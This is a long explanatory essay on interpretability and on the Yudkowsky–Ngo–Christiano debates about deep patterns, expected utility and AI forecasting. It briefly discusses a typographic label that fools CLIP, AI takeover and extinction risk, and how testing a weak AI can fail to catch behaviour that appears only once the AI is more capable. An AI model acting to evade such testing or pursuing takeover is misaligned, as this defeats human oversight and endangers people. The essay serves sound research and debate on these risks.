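# Whether humans can gain theory-level understanding of the internal patterns advanced AI systems develop

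## Two meanings of a deep pattern

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that get their behaviour from training. A developer chooses the general design and supplies the data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the system performs well. Its developers usually cannot explain how it does so. AI safety researchers want to know whether people can understand such systems roughly as physicists understand engines, through a short theory that covers cases nobody has tried. The alternative is to keep testing the systems and hope the tests cover enough.

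Part of the debate depends on a phrase with two meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. In 2021 he held a series of written discussions with other researchers about how hard that is to prevent, and he repeatedly appealed to depth. He told the researcher Richard Ngo that people who propose an AI with one ability but without some related one lack a deep model of intelligence, and so miss what the two abilities have in common. Here depth describes a theory in someone's head. In the same conversation he complained that the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had not found sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns, by which he meant patterns in the machinery inside the program.

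Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, distinguished the two meanings in *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* (2021), after Yudkowsky's comment on a draft made clear that he had been using "deep patterns" in both ways. Shimi used "deep knowledge" for a form of human theory and the habits of reasoning that go with it. He used "deep cognition" for the kind of pattern that Yudkowsky expects inside an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's. Shimi thought the two were linked and analogous, but he wrote almost nothing about deep cognition because he did not understand it well enough to write anything that would convince himself or Yudkowsky. He warned that he might be wrong even about deep knowledge, though he took Yudkowsky's feedback as a sign that he was not far off.

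From here on, *theoretical knowledge* means a compact causal account that people hold, which rules out possibilities and lets them rederive much else that they know. *Learned structure* means the organisation that training creates inside a system and that produces its performance. Deep cognition is a general, goal-directed kind of learned structure. A trained spam filter, for example, has learned structure but not deep cognition.

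### A theory of flight and a trained flyer

Flight is a convenient example because people have the theory and birds have the skill. The lift *L* on a wing depends on the density of the air *ρ*, the airspeed *V*, the wing area *S* and a number called the lift coefficient, *C*, which varies with the wing's shape and the angle at which it meets the air. Rearranged, the relation gives the coefficient that a flyer needs:

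*C* = 2*L* / (*ρV*²*S*)

A bird needs lift equal to its weight to stay level, so at half the speed it needs four times the lift coefficient. It cannot raise the coefficient indefinitely, because past a certain angle of attack the air separates from the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls.

With that much theory, we can work out things about a bird we have never seen fly. *Optimization of avian perching manoeuvres* (KleinHeerenbrink, France and colleagues, 2022) gives the measurements of a 0.66 kg juvenile Harris' hawk with a wing area of 0.19 square metres. In ordinary air, the hawk needs a lift coefficient of 4 to carry its weight at about 3.8 metres per second, and nearly 11 at 2.3 metres per second, its average landing speed. No wing can sustain a coefficient close to 11 in a steady glide, so the hawk has to reach its perch by some manoeuvre.

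Hawks found a deep pattern without using algebra. Researchers used motion capture to record four hawks flying between perches 5 to 12 metres apart. Three were juveniles that had previously flown only short distances. They flapped straight across on their first few flights, but soon switched to the route that experienced birds take: a powered dive, then an upward glide, then a sharp pitch-up that brings the body almost vertical as the feet touch the perch.

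The researchers knew the aerodynamics, but their first guess about what the birds had learned was still wrong. They expected the hawks to take the route that uses the least energy, with the quickest route as the main alternative. According to their flight model, the least-energy route is an almost level path with a long glide, and the quickest is a long, shallow dive with a short glide. The hawks' 1,576 flights matched neither route and instead fit one that keeps the distance flown after the stall as short as possible. The team counted this distance from the point where the required coefficient passes 4, and lower thresholds gave similar answers. On average, the predicted turning point between dive and climb differed from the observed one by no more than about half a per cent of the distance between perches. That is a close match, but it comes from four birds, and the team proposed this objective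 only after energy and time had failed to explain the flights.

The theory of flight and the skill of flying can exist without each other. Engineers have had the lift equation for generations, but in 2022 most autonomous aircraft still could not perch at speed. The hawks perch superbly and have no aerodynamics to pass on. Having wings is not enough to give a bird the skill, either. *Adult vultures outperform juveniles in challenging thermal soaring conditions* reports that in moderate crosswinds adults climb faster on rising warm air than juveniles with a similar weight per area of wing, apparently because the adults keep closer to the centre of the updraught. In weak winds the juveniles do about as well. Experience has changed something in the adult birds that the theory of wings does not describe.

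A theory of the hawk's skill would be different from aerodynamics, which is a theory of air and wings. The result about stall distance is a first piece of a theory of the skill, but it describes the skill only from outside. It identifies what the flights keep small and leaves open how the bird's brain does this. Similarly, people already have good theories of many domains in which trained AI systems perform, but it is much less settled whether they can also develop a theory of the structure inside those systems.

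### How training builds structure that nobody designed

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. Before training the weights are random and the output is useless. To improve it, the developer defines a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from what the developer wanted. The standard training method, gradient descent, then works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

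*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*Loss*/∂*w*

Here *w* is the weight and *η* is a small step size. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a single weight *w*, which starts at 0.5. For an input of 2, the right answer is 3, but the network outputs 1, so the squared-error loss is 4. The derivative is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights together in this way, over an enormous number of examples.

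Nobody decides what a given unit in a neural network is for. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) write that developers choose in advance the number of layers and units, how the units connect, the function each unit applies, the loss and the learning algorithm. The rest of how the system works arises in training, where components take on specialised roles that programmers do not usually foresee. They therefore recommend that researchers study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by taking it apart, assigning functions to its parts and testing those assignments by experiment. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research of this kind, which explains a trained network by finding the parts and computations that cause its outputs.

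A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its *activations*, the numbers its units output, change with the input. If a layer has a thousand units, its activations for a given input are a list of a thousand numbers, or a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input or the task that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction in that space. The direction is a particular mixture of units, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the network represents the property. A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation.

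The standard illustration comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues, writing in the online journal *Distill*, found units in it that respond to curves and traced their connections back towards the input to see how they do so. Kästner and Crook report that the circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights and constants. Its earliest units respond to small striped patches at particular angles. Later units combine these into rough lines, then into lines and simple curves, and finally into full curves. To test whether the units had merely learned a handful of curved objects, the group showed them artificial curves with varying colour and fill, and the units still responded. One member of the group then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, working only from the description of the circuit, and it responded to the same images much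 as the original did.

When researchers don't know where to look for a feature, they often begin with a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. The method comes from one neuroscientists use to find patterns in recordings of brain activity. To look for grammatical tense, for example, a researcher records a language model's activations as it processes thousands of sentences, then trains a weighted sum of those activations to distinguish past from present. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense, but the network may not use it.

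To show that the network uses the direction the probe found, a researcher needs an *intervention*, a change to the activations or weights that tests whether a part of the network causes a behaviour. The researcher would remove or reverse the direction and run the model again. If the verbs in the output change tense and little else changes, the direction is probably part of the cause. If nothing changes, either the probe found a by-product or the network has another way to produce the same result.

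### Why access to every weight is not yet understanding

The developer of a neural network can read every weight at full precision, record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. A neuroscientist would envy this position, and might ask what more there could be to understand.

A complete list of a network's weights reproduces its behaviour without explaining it. To learn what the network does with an input, one has to run it, and the result covers only that input. Nobody could try every input. A colour image 224 pixels square, for example, consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are more than 10 to the power 362,000 possible images. Kästner and Crook define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for somebody's purpose. By that definition, a network can be fully open to inspection and still be opaque, because nobody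 has yet worked out which of its patterns matter.

CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text from the internet, shows the practical difference. If somebody sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Its developers could read its weights, and ordinary reliability tests had not revealed the problem. A tool that highlights the important region of the picture would correctly highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label causes the mistake. Researchers found the explanation by studying CLIP's neurons, some of which respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. After that, the mistake was easy to predict, even for labels that nobody had tried.

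### Four tests and three targets

CLIP's neurons explain one mistake, and the curve circuit one component. Theory-level understanding ought to mean more than that, and the working standard here, which is a choice and not a convention of the field, sets four tests for an explanation of learned structure:

- It is much shorter than the network.
- It predicts cases that nobody has tried.
- It says what the system cannot do.
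- It carries over to other networks.

These tests stay close to what Shimi asks of theoretical knowledge. When one reader objected that Yudkowsky's appeals to depth came down to "Trust me", Shimi proposed a way to check them. The check is to identify which successful hypotheses the supposed insight compresses, see whether one can really rederive them from it, and then apply it to other problems to see whether it eliminates a good share of the possible answers. Untried cases matter because anyone can fit a story to known results. The last test matters because someone who knew one hawk completely but could say nothing about a gull would only have a description of one bird.

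By this standard, the curve circuit does well on length, since a few English sentences replace about 50,000 numbers. It also does well on prediction, as the artificial curves and the hand-built copy showed. It does only partly well on limits. The description implies that a change of colour alone should not switch a curve unit off, but this rules out much less than the ban on perpetual motion machines does. The copy is not evidence of carry-over, because its maker deliberately built the structure in. That evidence would have to come from other networks that developed the same circuit through their own training.

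The value of a pass also depends on what someone set out to explain. The target may be one behaviour, such as CLIP's mistake with the apple, or one whole network. Kästner and Crook call an explanation "holistic" only if it captures the entire functional structure of a trained model. They distinguish this from the "global" methods of explainable AI, which yield some fact about a model as a whole, such as the average effect of one input variable, without showing how the model works. The target may also be trained networks in general, in which case the aim is to explain what any network produced by a given kind of training will tend to contain and what it cannot contain.

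Progress on one target can bring almost no progress on the others. Olah's group produced an account of the first five layers of InceptionV1, and Kästner and Crook take this as proof of principle that a fine-grained account of a complex network is possible. A more cautious reading is that such an account is possible for the early layers of a vision network, where the features happen to be lines and curves, which people already had words for. A law about all networks might be true and useful and still not explain why CLIP confuses an apple with a phone, just as the conservation of energy does not determine which route a hawk takes to its perch.

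Yudkowsky's claims about deep cognition concern systems that did not exist at the time. A full account of GPT-3 would be relevant to those claims only if there were reason to expect the later systems to share its structure, and only a general theory of trained networks could give that reason.

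## How a theory of intelligence predicts

Nobody has observed an AI far more capable than people, so forecasts of what one would do have to rest on something else. Yudkowsky set out his view of how to make them in a 2008 public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, through a long series of inventions that each made the next possible, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky argued that an AI good enough at improving its own design could pull far ahead in a short time. Hanson relied on the record of past growth, which Yudkowsky thought would stop being a guide at about the time it mattered most.

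### Trends and their causes

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Yudkowsky had no great objection to someone in 2008 extending the trend to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of machines much smarter than people, as he thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil was doing. Human engineers produce the doublings, and the pace presumably depends in part on how fast they think. If machines take over the engineering, the trend will have a new cause, and decades of data from human engineering will be little help in predicting it. A forecaster who has only the trend may not notice when its cause changes, because he never asked what the cause was.

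Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, and Yudkowsky made the comparison himself in 2013. The Phillips curve plots inflation against unemployment, and it once seemed to offer governments a bargain: accept somewhat higher inflation and get lower unemployment. But the data came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it gave that up in order to push unemployment down, employers and employees came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas drew the general lesson in 1976, that a relation observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy. A simple textbook version has expectations in it explicitly:

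inflation = expected inflation − *a* × (unemployment − normal unemployment)

Suppose *a* is 1, normal unemployment is 5 per cent and everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent. Lowering unemployment to 4 per cent then raises inflation to 3 per cent, which is consistent with the old data. Once people expect 3 per cent inflation, the same unemployment rate produces 4 per cent, and once they expect 4, it produces 5. The old curve was accurate while expectations did not change, so more data from those years would only have made economists more confident in it.

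Yudkowsky recommended theories over track records only for some problems. When we know every piece of a problem precisely, as with the path of a moon rocket, we can calculate an outcome that has never occurred before. For ordinary projects, he recommended the track record. Someone estimating when they will finish their Christmas shopping does better to recall when they finished last year than to imagine the trips in detail. When the causes themselves are new, neither precise calculation nor the track record works, so he would use the best causal model available and accept only loose, qualitative conclusions, on the few questions where the evidence leans heavily one way.

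A small calculation shows why the conclusions are imprecise. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 24 months, half of it thinking and half building and testing, and AI engineers can do the thinking ten times faster. The next generation then takes 1.2 + 12 = 13.2 months. If thinking instead accounts for 22 of the 24 months, the next generation takes 2.2 + 2 = 4.2 months. Progress speeds up in both cases, but by very different amounts, and we can't determine from the causal story alone which case we are in. Yudkowsky was willing to predict that things should speed up, but not that a doubling time would halve.

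### What a causal theory rules out

The comparison he returns to most often is thermodynamics. A heat engine draws heat from something at temperature *T*₁, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something colder, at *T*₂. With temperatures in kelvin, the share it turns into work can never exceed

1 − *T*₂ / *T*₁

A heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can be at most 50 per cent efficient. If an inventor claims 60 per cent, a physicist can reject the claim without looking at the drawings. She would suspect a hidden source of energy or a faulty measurement long before she doubted the second law of thermodynamics. But she could not use the law to predict who will build the next engine, or whether its efficiency will be 35 or 40 per cent.

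Yudkowsky wants a theory of intelligence that works in the same way, and he mostly uses the one he has to reject proposals. In 2008 he considered a plan to test an AI while it is weaker than people and correct whatever goes wrong. He argued that the plan could appear to succeed throughout that stage and fail afterwards, because a weak AI can't yet create the unusual conditions under which the plan fails. He could argue this without knowing what the AI would do, because the argument depends only on the claim that greater ability opens up options the designers never tested.

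Exclusions can also support a positive forecast. If a theory eliminates every known possibility but one, the remaining one becomes more likely. In 2013 Yudkowsky defended his expectation of an intelligence explosion in roughly this way, arguing that the historical record rules out most of the growth curves that would not lead to one. Such an argument is only as reliable as its list of possibilities, and that list is much less reliable for a technology nobody has built than for heat engines. Yudkowsky admits this difference and does not claim that his argument is as strong as a physicist's. He told Ngo that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would simply say that nobody can build the thing, and there would be no debate.

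### Compression, rederivation and Einstein

Yudkowsky mainly uses compression to test whether a claim that something is impossible reflects a real constraint or a prejudice. As in Shimi's check, the theory must yield the other facts about its subject without special assumptions added along the way. Yudkowsky recommends imagining that a piece of knowledge has vanished from one's mind and asking whether one could regenerate it. Someone who understands geometry could prove Pythagoras' theorem again, but someone who had only memorised it could not. Moore's law fails the compression test because, although it is short, very little else about chips follows from it.

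Conservation of energy passes this test. Physicists can use a theorem by the mathematician Emmy Noether to derive it from the fact that the laws of physics do not change over time. One commenter on Yudkowsky's second discussion with Ngo used this case to argue that deep theories deserve more confidence than handy generalisations do. Someone who doesn't know the derivation can imagine a universe like ours except that energy is not conserved. The derivation shows that this description contradicts itself, so a critic would need to find a fault in the derivation or its premises.

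Yudkowsky's favourite example of deep knowledge is Einstein's sense, before he had general relativity, of what physical laws are like. Einstein drew this sense from the laws already known. He thought, for instance, that nobody should be able to distinguish their own acceleration from the rest of the universe accelerating the other way. Constraints like that narrowed the possible theories of gravity before any new measurement.

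Narrowing down the candidates takes most of the evidence. If a million candidate equations start out equally likely, raising one of them to a probability of 10 per cent takes about 17 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Going from 10 per cent to 80 takes only about 5 more. A scientist who seriously considers the right equation therefore already has most of the evidence she needs to believe it, even if she calls it a guess. Yudkowsky infers that people who repeatedly guess well must have a method.

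But he overstated the history. In his telling, Einstein used the orbit of Mercury only to check an answer he had reached by other means, and never needed further experimental evidence to correct a mistake along the way. A reader of Shimi's post pointed out that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already disputed this. Einstein spent more than a year on a wrong approach, and he abandoned it partly because his calculations did not fit Mercury's motion. The same reader added that physicists, unlike AI safety researchers, get a lot of data without having to run experiments. For example, if a theory of gravity implies that things fall away from each other, its inventor knows at once that it is wrong.

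Shimi granted that Yudkowsky had probably exaggerated, but he thought the main point held, because checking a couple of numbers could not have picked the right equation out of millions unless something had already ruled out nearly all of them. That seems correct. But Einstein's principles, which were about as good as such principles get, still left enough possibilities that he went wrong for a year before he used measurements of Mercury's orbit to correct his mistake. A theorist of advanced AI who makes a similar mistake may have no measurement to correct it until somebody has built the system.

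### Expected utility as the candidate theory

Yudkowsky's own candidate for a compact theory of intelligence is expected utility. An agent assigns each possible outcome *o* a number *u*(*o*), its utility, which represents how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

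The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose one plan has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10, another has a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 30, and failure is worth nothing in either case. The totals are 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the agent takes the second plan, even though it is riskier.

Yudkowsky thinks that few people appreciate how strong this idea is without practice. In his second discussion with Ngo, in September 2021, he suggested practicing a few dozen times on agents whose choices supposedly do not fit expected utility, each time working out how to extract money from the agent. The standard example is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with C and 100 dollars. A trader offers B in exchange for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, then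 C for A and a dollar. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with C again and 97 dollars. After 33 rounds it has C and one dollar. No assignment of utilities fits its preferences, because it would require *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A).

Inconsistent probabilities have a similar cost. If an agent believes that rain and no rain tomorrow are each 60 per cent likely, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost 1.20 dollars and pay one dollar whatever the weather, so the agent loses 20 cents.

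In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind such arguments. If an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions on how it treats mixtures of gambles, then one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The coherence argument adds the empirical claim that violations waste resources, so whatever shapes a mind to be effective will tend to remove them. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the possible paths to them, and roughly multiply the two when it divides limited resources among competing plans. He thinks this pattern can extend far beyond the cases that produced it because the pattern is simple, even if the brain or network that contains it is large.

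Taken alone, the theorem rules out hardly any behaviour. Suppose the agent in the money pump enjoys swapping and is happy to pay three dollars a round for it, as people pay for fairground rides. Its preferences are then about whole sequences of events, and they are no longer circular. More generally, any behaviour, even that of a stone lying still, counts as perfect maximisation if we assign utility 1 to the exact history it produces and utility 0 to every other history.

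Ngo pressed this point by asking what a human utility function ranges over, giving the example of someone whose sense of honour leads them to turn down money. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might see honour as helping a person navigate towards some outcome, even if the person never thinks of it that way. He may well be right about honour, but his reply leaves much to the interpreter, who can always look for a further goal when the obvious one doesn't fit.

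A defender of the theory can answer that utility functions differ in length. A short function over ordinary outcomes, such as money or territory, gives us substantial information about an agent if it predicts what the agent will do in untried circumstances, whereas a function that merely lists the agent's actions does not. This is the compression test again, and it is a good answer. It also makes whether the theory applies to a given mind an empirical question, because no theorem guarantees that the mind has a short utility function over outcomes.

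Coherence also differs from consequentialism, which in this debate means choosing outputs by searching for those whose predicted results score highly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who largely shares Yudkowsky's taste in theories, made this distinction in the comments on the second discussion. A physical system can have something like a consistent utility without choosing anything, and a planner with enough resources can reach its goals while wasting a good deal of them.

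### The demand for advance predictions

Hanson, Christiano and Ngo each asked how anyone could check Yudkowsky's theory. Hanson complained in 2008 that if Yudkowsky could not usefully connect his abstractions to the historical record, he had better have some other data. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects advanced AI to arrive more gradually than Yudkowsky does, noticed that Yudkowsky kept describing how events would surprise people with Christiano's views. He thought Yudkowsky must be making some prediction to say that. Ngo argued that people have often become attached to a theory because it fits the known facts beautifully, and have greatly overestimated how far those facts support it. He thought that making risky predictions in advance was about the only reliable protection against this mistake, and he could not see that anyone had done so with expected utility.

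One of Yudkowsky's replies was that a deep theory makes few new predictions because people have usually noticed its consequences already, for shallower reasons. For example, evolutionary psychology implies that people will enjoy sex. Without the theory, there is no reason why people should not long to roll down hills instead, but a sceptic will give it no credit because everybody already knew that people enjoy sex. Similarly, expected utility implies that if a government bans one way of making money, people who want money will look for another. He also pointed out that there are only two known cases of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings. People who refuse to theorise from two cases will still have expectations about AI, based on some theory they haven't stated.

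Yudkowsky's most interesting reply was that Ngo had put expected utility in the wrong category. He asked Ngo whether probability was a deep theory, and what novel prediction it had made. Ngo offered the applications of the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for expected utility, which he thought would be too easy. In a later comment he imagined someone asking Newton to prove that calculus was powerful, when they should have asked how he knew that his use of it fitted the planets. Expected utility is also a piece of mathematics, and we need evidence about whether a given mind resembles it.

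Ngo accepted much of this but first wanted to know how definite the theory was. Expected utility is well defined in small artificial problems, but he suspected that outside them it might amount to a set of intuitions about how the formalism should extend. He would also struggle to say how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, because nobody has said what its equations would mean there, even though money flows and markets can be turbulent. Theories this loose can be made to fit any outcome. Someone who sees AI as the last stage of capitalism can treat human extinction as confirmation, since it would show capitalism at its most destructive. Ngo wanted advance predictions mainly to separate definite ideas from suggestive metaphors, and said he would want that even if he were the only person in the world.

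Wentworth tried to supply such a prediction for metabolism, and said that he had not seen any experimental results that bore on it. A bacterium can often convert a substance A into B and also convert B back into A. Suppose the first conversion uses one unit of ATP, the molecule that carries a cell's energy, and the second uses none. Write *v* for the value of a substance to the cell. The first conversion is worthwhile only if *v*(B) is at least *v*(A) + *v*(ATP), and the second only if *v*(A) is at least *v*(B). Both conditions can hold at once only if ATP is worth nothing to the cell. Otherwise, a cell that ran both conversions would be in a money pump, using up ATP to turn A into B and back again, so it should shut one of them down. Wentworth generalised this to the whole metabolism, predicting that at any given time some single set of values for all the substances will fit the cell's behaviour,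 meaning that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The value of a stored resource such as fat should be a weighted average of what it would be worth in the environments the organism might meet later.

Wentworth expected exceptions, particularly in cells' signalling networks, where a cell may burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to react quickly. He also predicted that biologists who examined an exception would find a useful function they had overlooked. Shimi objected that this made the theory sound unfalsifiable. Wentworth answered that the second prediction was as falsifiable as the first, because if biologists examined an exception and found no hidden function, that would be very strong evidence against expected utility.

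This prediction meets Ngo's demand better than anything Yudkowsky offered, and Ngo called it a very useful example. Confirming it would be evidence that strong selection reduces waste, but it would not settle much about AI. A biologist who had never heard of expected utility might also guess that natural selection discourages waste, and the prediction concerns cells that selection has been refining for billions of years. Researchers have to study trained systems to find out whether training a neural network produces the same pattern, and how early.

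### The record of forecasts

The 2008 debate has since become a test case, because AI advanced a long way by a route that neither side had stressed. Yudkowsky had argued that AI could go far by rewriting itself. Instead, developers first ran general learning methods with enormous amounts of computing power, and the results kept improving. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his mistake was an instance of what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure. For example, a company that cannot hire enough programmers fails before it has a million users to serve. Similarly, Hanson's case for slow progress broke down before self-improvement became relevant. Yudkowsky had not considered that possibility because he was absorbed in the more exciting prospect of self-improvement. He maintains that his argument about self-improvement was correct, and that a sufficiently advanced AI could still improve itself very fast.

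Ngo responded that anyone who turns such an argument into a forecast also assumes that nothing else will matter first, and that with this premise included, the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky agreed and said it is better to state such premises aloud. The same point applies to expected utility. Someone may be right about where sufficiently capable minds end up and still be badly wrong about which systems people will be dealing with in ten years.

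In a later conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Ngo asked what Yudkowsky had predicted, in about 2008 to 2015, about the abilities AI would have before it became general. Yudkowsky could think of nothing in particular, and added that on his model he should not expect to know such things except in a rare flash of predictability. He thought GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it.

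The same conversation shows how hard it is to find a test. Yudkowsky suspected that without much general intelligence, gradient descent could not produce a system that was better at science than even a very dull adult. Ngo thought this was a strong prediction, and asked about a future language model that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky answered that a system could do this by rearranging points it had read, which would have nothing to do with real science. He also allowed that machine-written papers might get through peer review, and Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find tests on which their predictions would differ. If a trained model does good research, Yudkowsky can say either that his prediction failed or that the model has general intelligence after all. To decide which is true, we would need a way to measure general intelligence that does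 not depend on performance, and nobody in the conversation had one.

He did sometimes make definite predictions. In the second discussion he said he expected advanced AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised". Driverless taxis now take paying passengers in several American cities, so his prediction would have been clearly wrong if he hadn't corrected it.

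Christiano and Yudkowsky had limited success finding something to bet on. Christiano proposed a bet on whether the world economy would grow by over 10 per cent a year for four consecutive years before 2045, which he gave more than a 25 per cent chance. He admitted the bet was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world was about to end. To let Yudkowsky take the bolder side, they also looked for a near-term event that he thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but they found none.

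Christiano and Yudkowsky did manage to disagree about whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025 (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). The AI had to be built before the contest. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky above 16. Christiano scored the outcomes in bits, using the ratio of the two probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit, so someone who had trusted them equally would then give him twice as much weight as Christiano. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

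In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to the company's description in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The bet's wording was open to dispute, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had later settled on a system built before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano hoped that both the bet and the market would follow the later wording because it was more precise. After OpenAI's announcement, one reader of Christiano's original post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky, and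 noted that the market had jumped to 93 per cent.

Yudkowsky clearly did better, but the margin is easy to exaggerate, since his forecast of 16 per cent means that he too expected no gold medal. Christiano based his figure on old problems and medal thresholds, Yudkowsky spent less time on his, and neither derived a number from a theory of intelligence. One commenter in 2022 believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16 per cent. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy and said he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion. He also withdrew the suggestion that observers should double the weight they give Yudkowsky, saying that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

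The reasons people gave in 2022 turned out to be less accurate than their numerical forecasts. Much of the discussion was about whether a specialised program could get lucky by turning geometry problems into algebra and working through the calculations. A former medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that the five easiest problems in 2015 would have suited such a program well. OpenAI's system was a general language model. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that its methods were not narrow or task-specific.

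### When AI does the research

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that the change of cause was AI taking over the work that improves AI. Christiano still expects a gradual transition because he thinks people will have somewhat weaker systems before they have very powerful ones, and the weaker systems will already have large effects. He made this testable by predicting that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

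Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over that claim. Yudkowsky accepted that there will always be a precursor but denied that its effects must be nearly as large. An hour before physicists had a critical nuclear pile, they had an almost critical one that was not comparably useful. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 per cent of the human impact. He also argued that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, added only a little to existing techniques yet broke the trend in the strength of Go programs. Christiano doubted the size of that jump. In a further discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asked Yudkowsky how he pictured the graph of chess engines' strength over time, and whether it jumped noticeably when neural networks arrived.

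Yudkowsky also told Ngo that complicated processes often contain thresholds, and that people imagine a smooth curve mainly when they don't know the details. Ngo answered that people will fill in for whatever AI systems can't yet do, which should smooth out the effects. Yudkowsky said that his own model contained something similar, and that it was why he expected little effect on economic output until AI could bypass the human economy altogether. Extending the calculation about chip generations shows how much smoothing to expect. If AI does a share *f* of the research work, and does it *s* times faster than people, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

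1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

| Share of the work done by AI | AI works 10 times faster | AI works 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5 times | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 9 times | 91 times |
| All of it | 10 times | 1,000 times |

If AI is only ten times faster than people, nearly half of the gain in speed has come by the time people do only a tenth of the work, and automating the last one per cent adds less than a tenth of the gain, much as Ngo's argument would suggest. If AI is a thousand times faster, the remaining human work limits the overall speed, and most of the gain comes from automating the last one per cent. Steady automation can then end in a sudden jump in speed. Some steps, such as building data centres or waiting for a long training run to finish, may not get faster however quickly anyone thinks, and those would keep *f*, the share of the work that AI speeds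 up, below one.

So AI research by AI is a change of cause of the kind Yudkowsky described, and an old trend in AI progress becomes a less reliable guide as the change proceeds. A sceptic can't use the trend to show that progress will stay on it, but the change of cause does not by itself imply an explosion either. A steeper trend would not be enough to show that the change had begun, since more money, chips or human researchers could also steepen it. A forecaster would need to measure how much of the work the systems do, how fast they do it and which steps still need people, because expected utility theory does not supply any of these quantities.

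## The structure a capable system is expected to learn

Yudkowsky's forecasts depend on a claim about learned structure as well as on his theory of intelligence. He expects that a trained system capable of original science will very probably contain consequentialism, a search for outputs with high-scoring results. Ngo thought a system might get a long way in science with much less of it. When they argued about this in September 2021, neither could settle it by looking inside a network. Researchers have since found planning in a few game-playing networks, all much smaller than the systems the two were arguing about.

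### Search, results and scores

Early in the first discussion, Ngo suggested that people might build AI that understands the world much better than they do but is much less agentic, that is, less inclined to act in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky answered by describing a kind of problem, and he avoided his usual terms for it because he thought they had confused people. An input *x* goes into a result function *r*, which gives the outcome. A scoring function *s* rates that outcome, and the solver looks for an input with a high value of

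*s*(*r*(*x*))

In bridge design, *x* is the design, *r* is the physics that determines how the finished bridge behaves, and *s* might be the load it can carry per dollar. Yudkowsky said that if the problems he thinks of in this way turned out not to be search problems, that would be new and exciting to him and would contradict his model.

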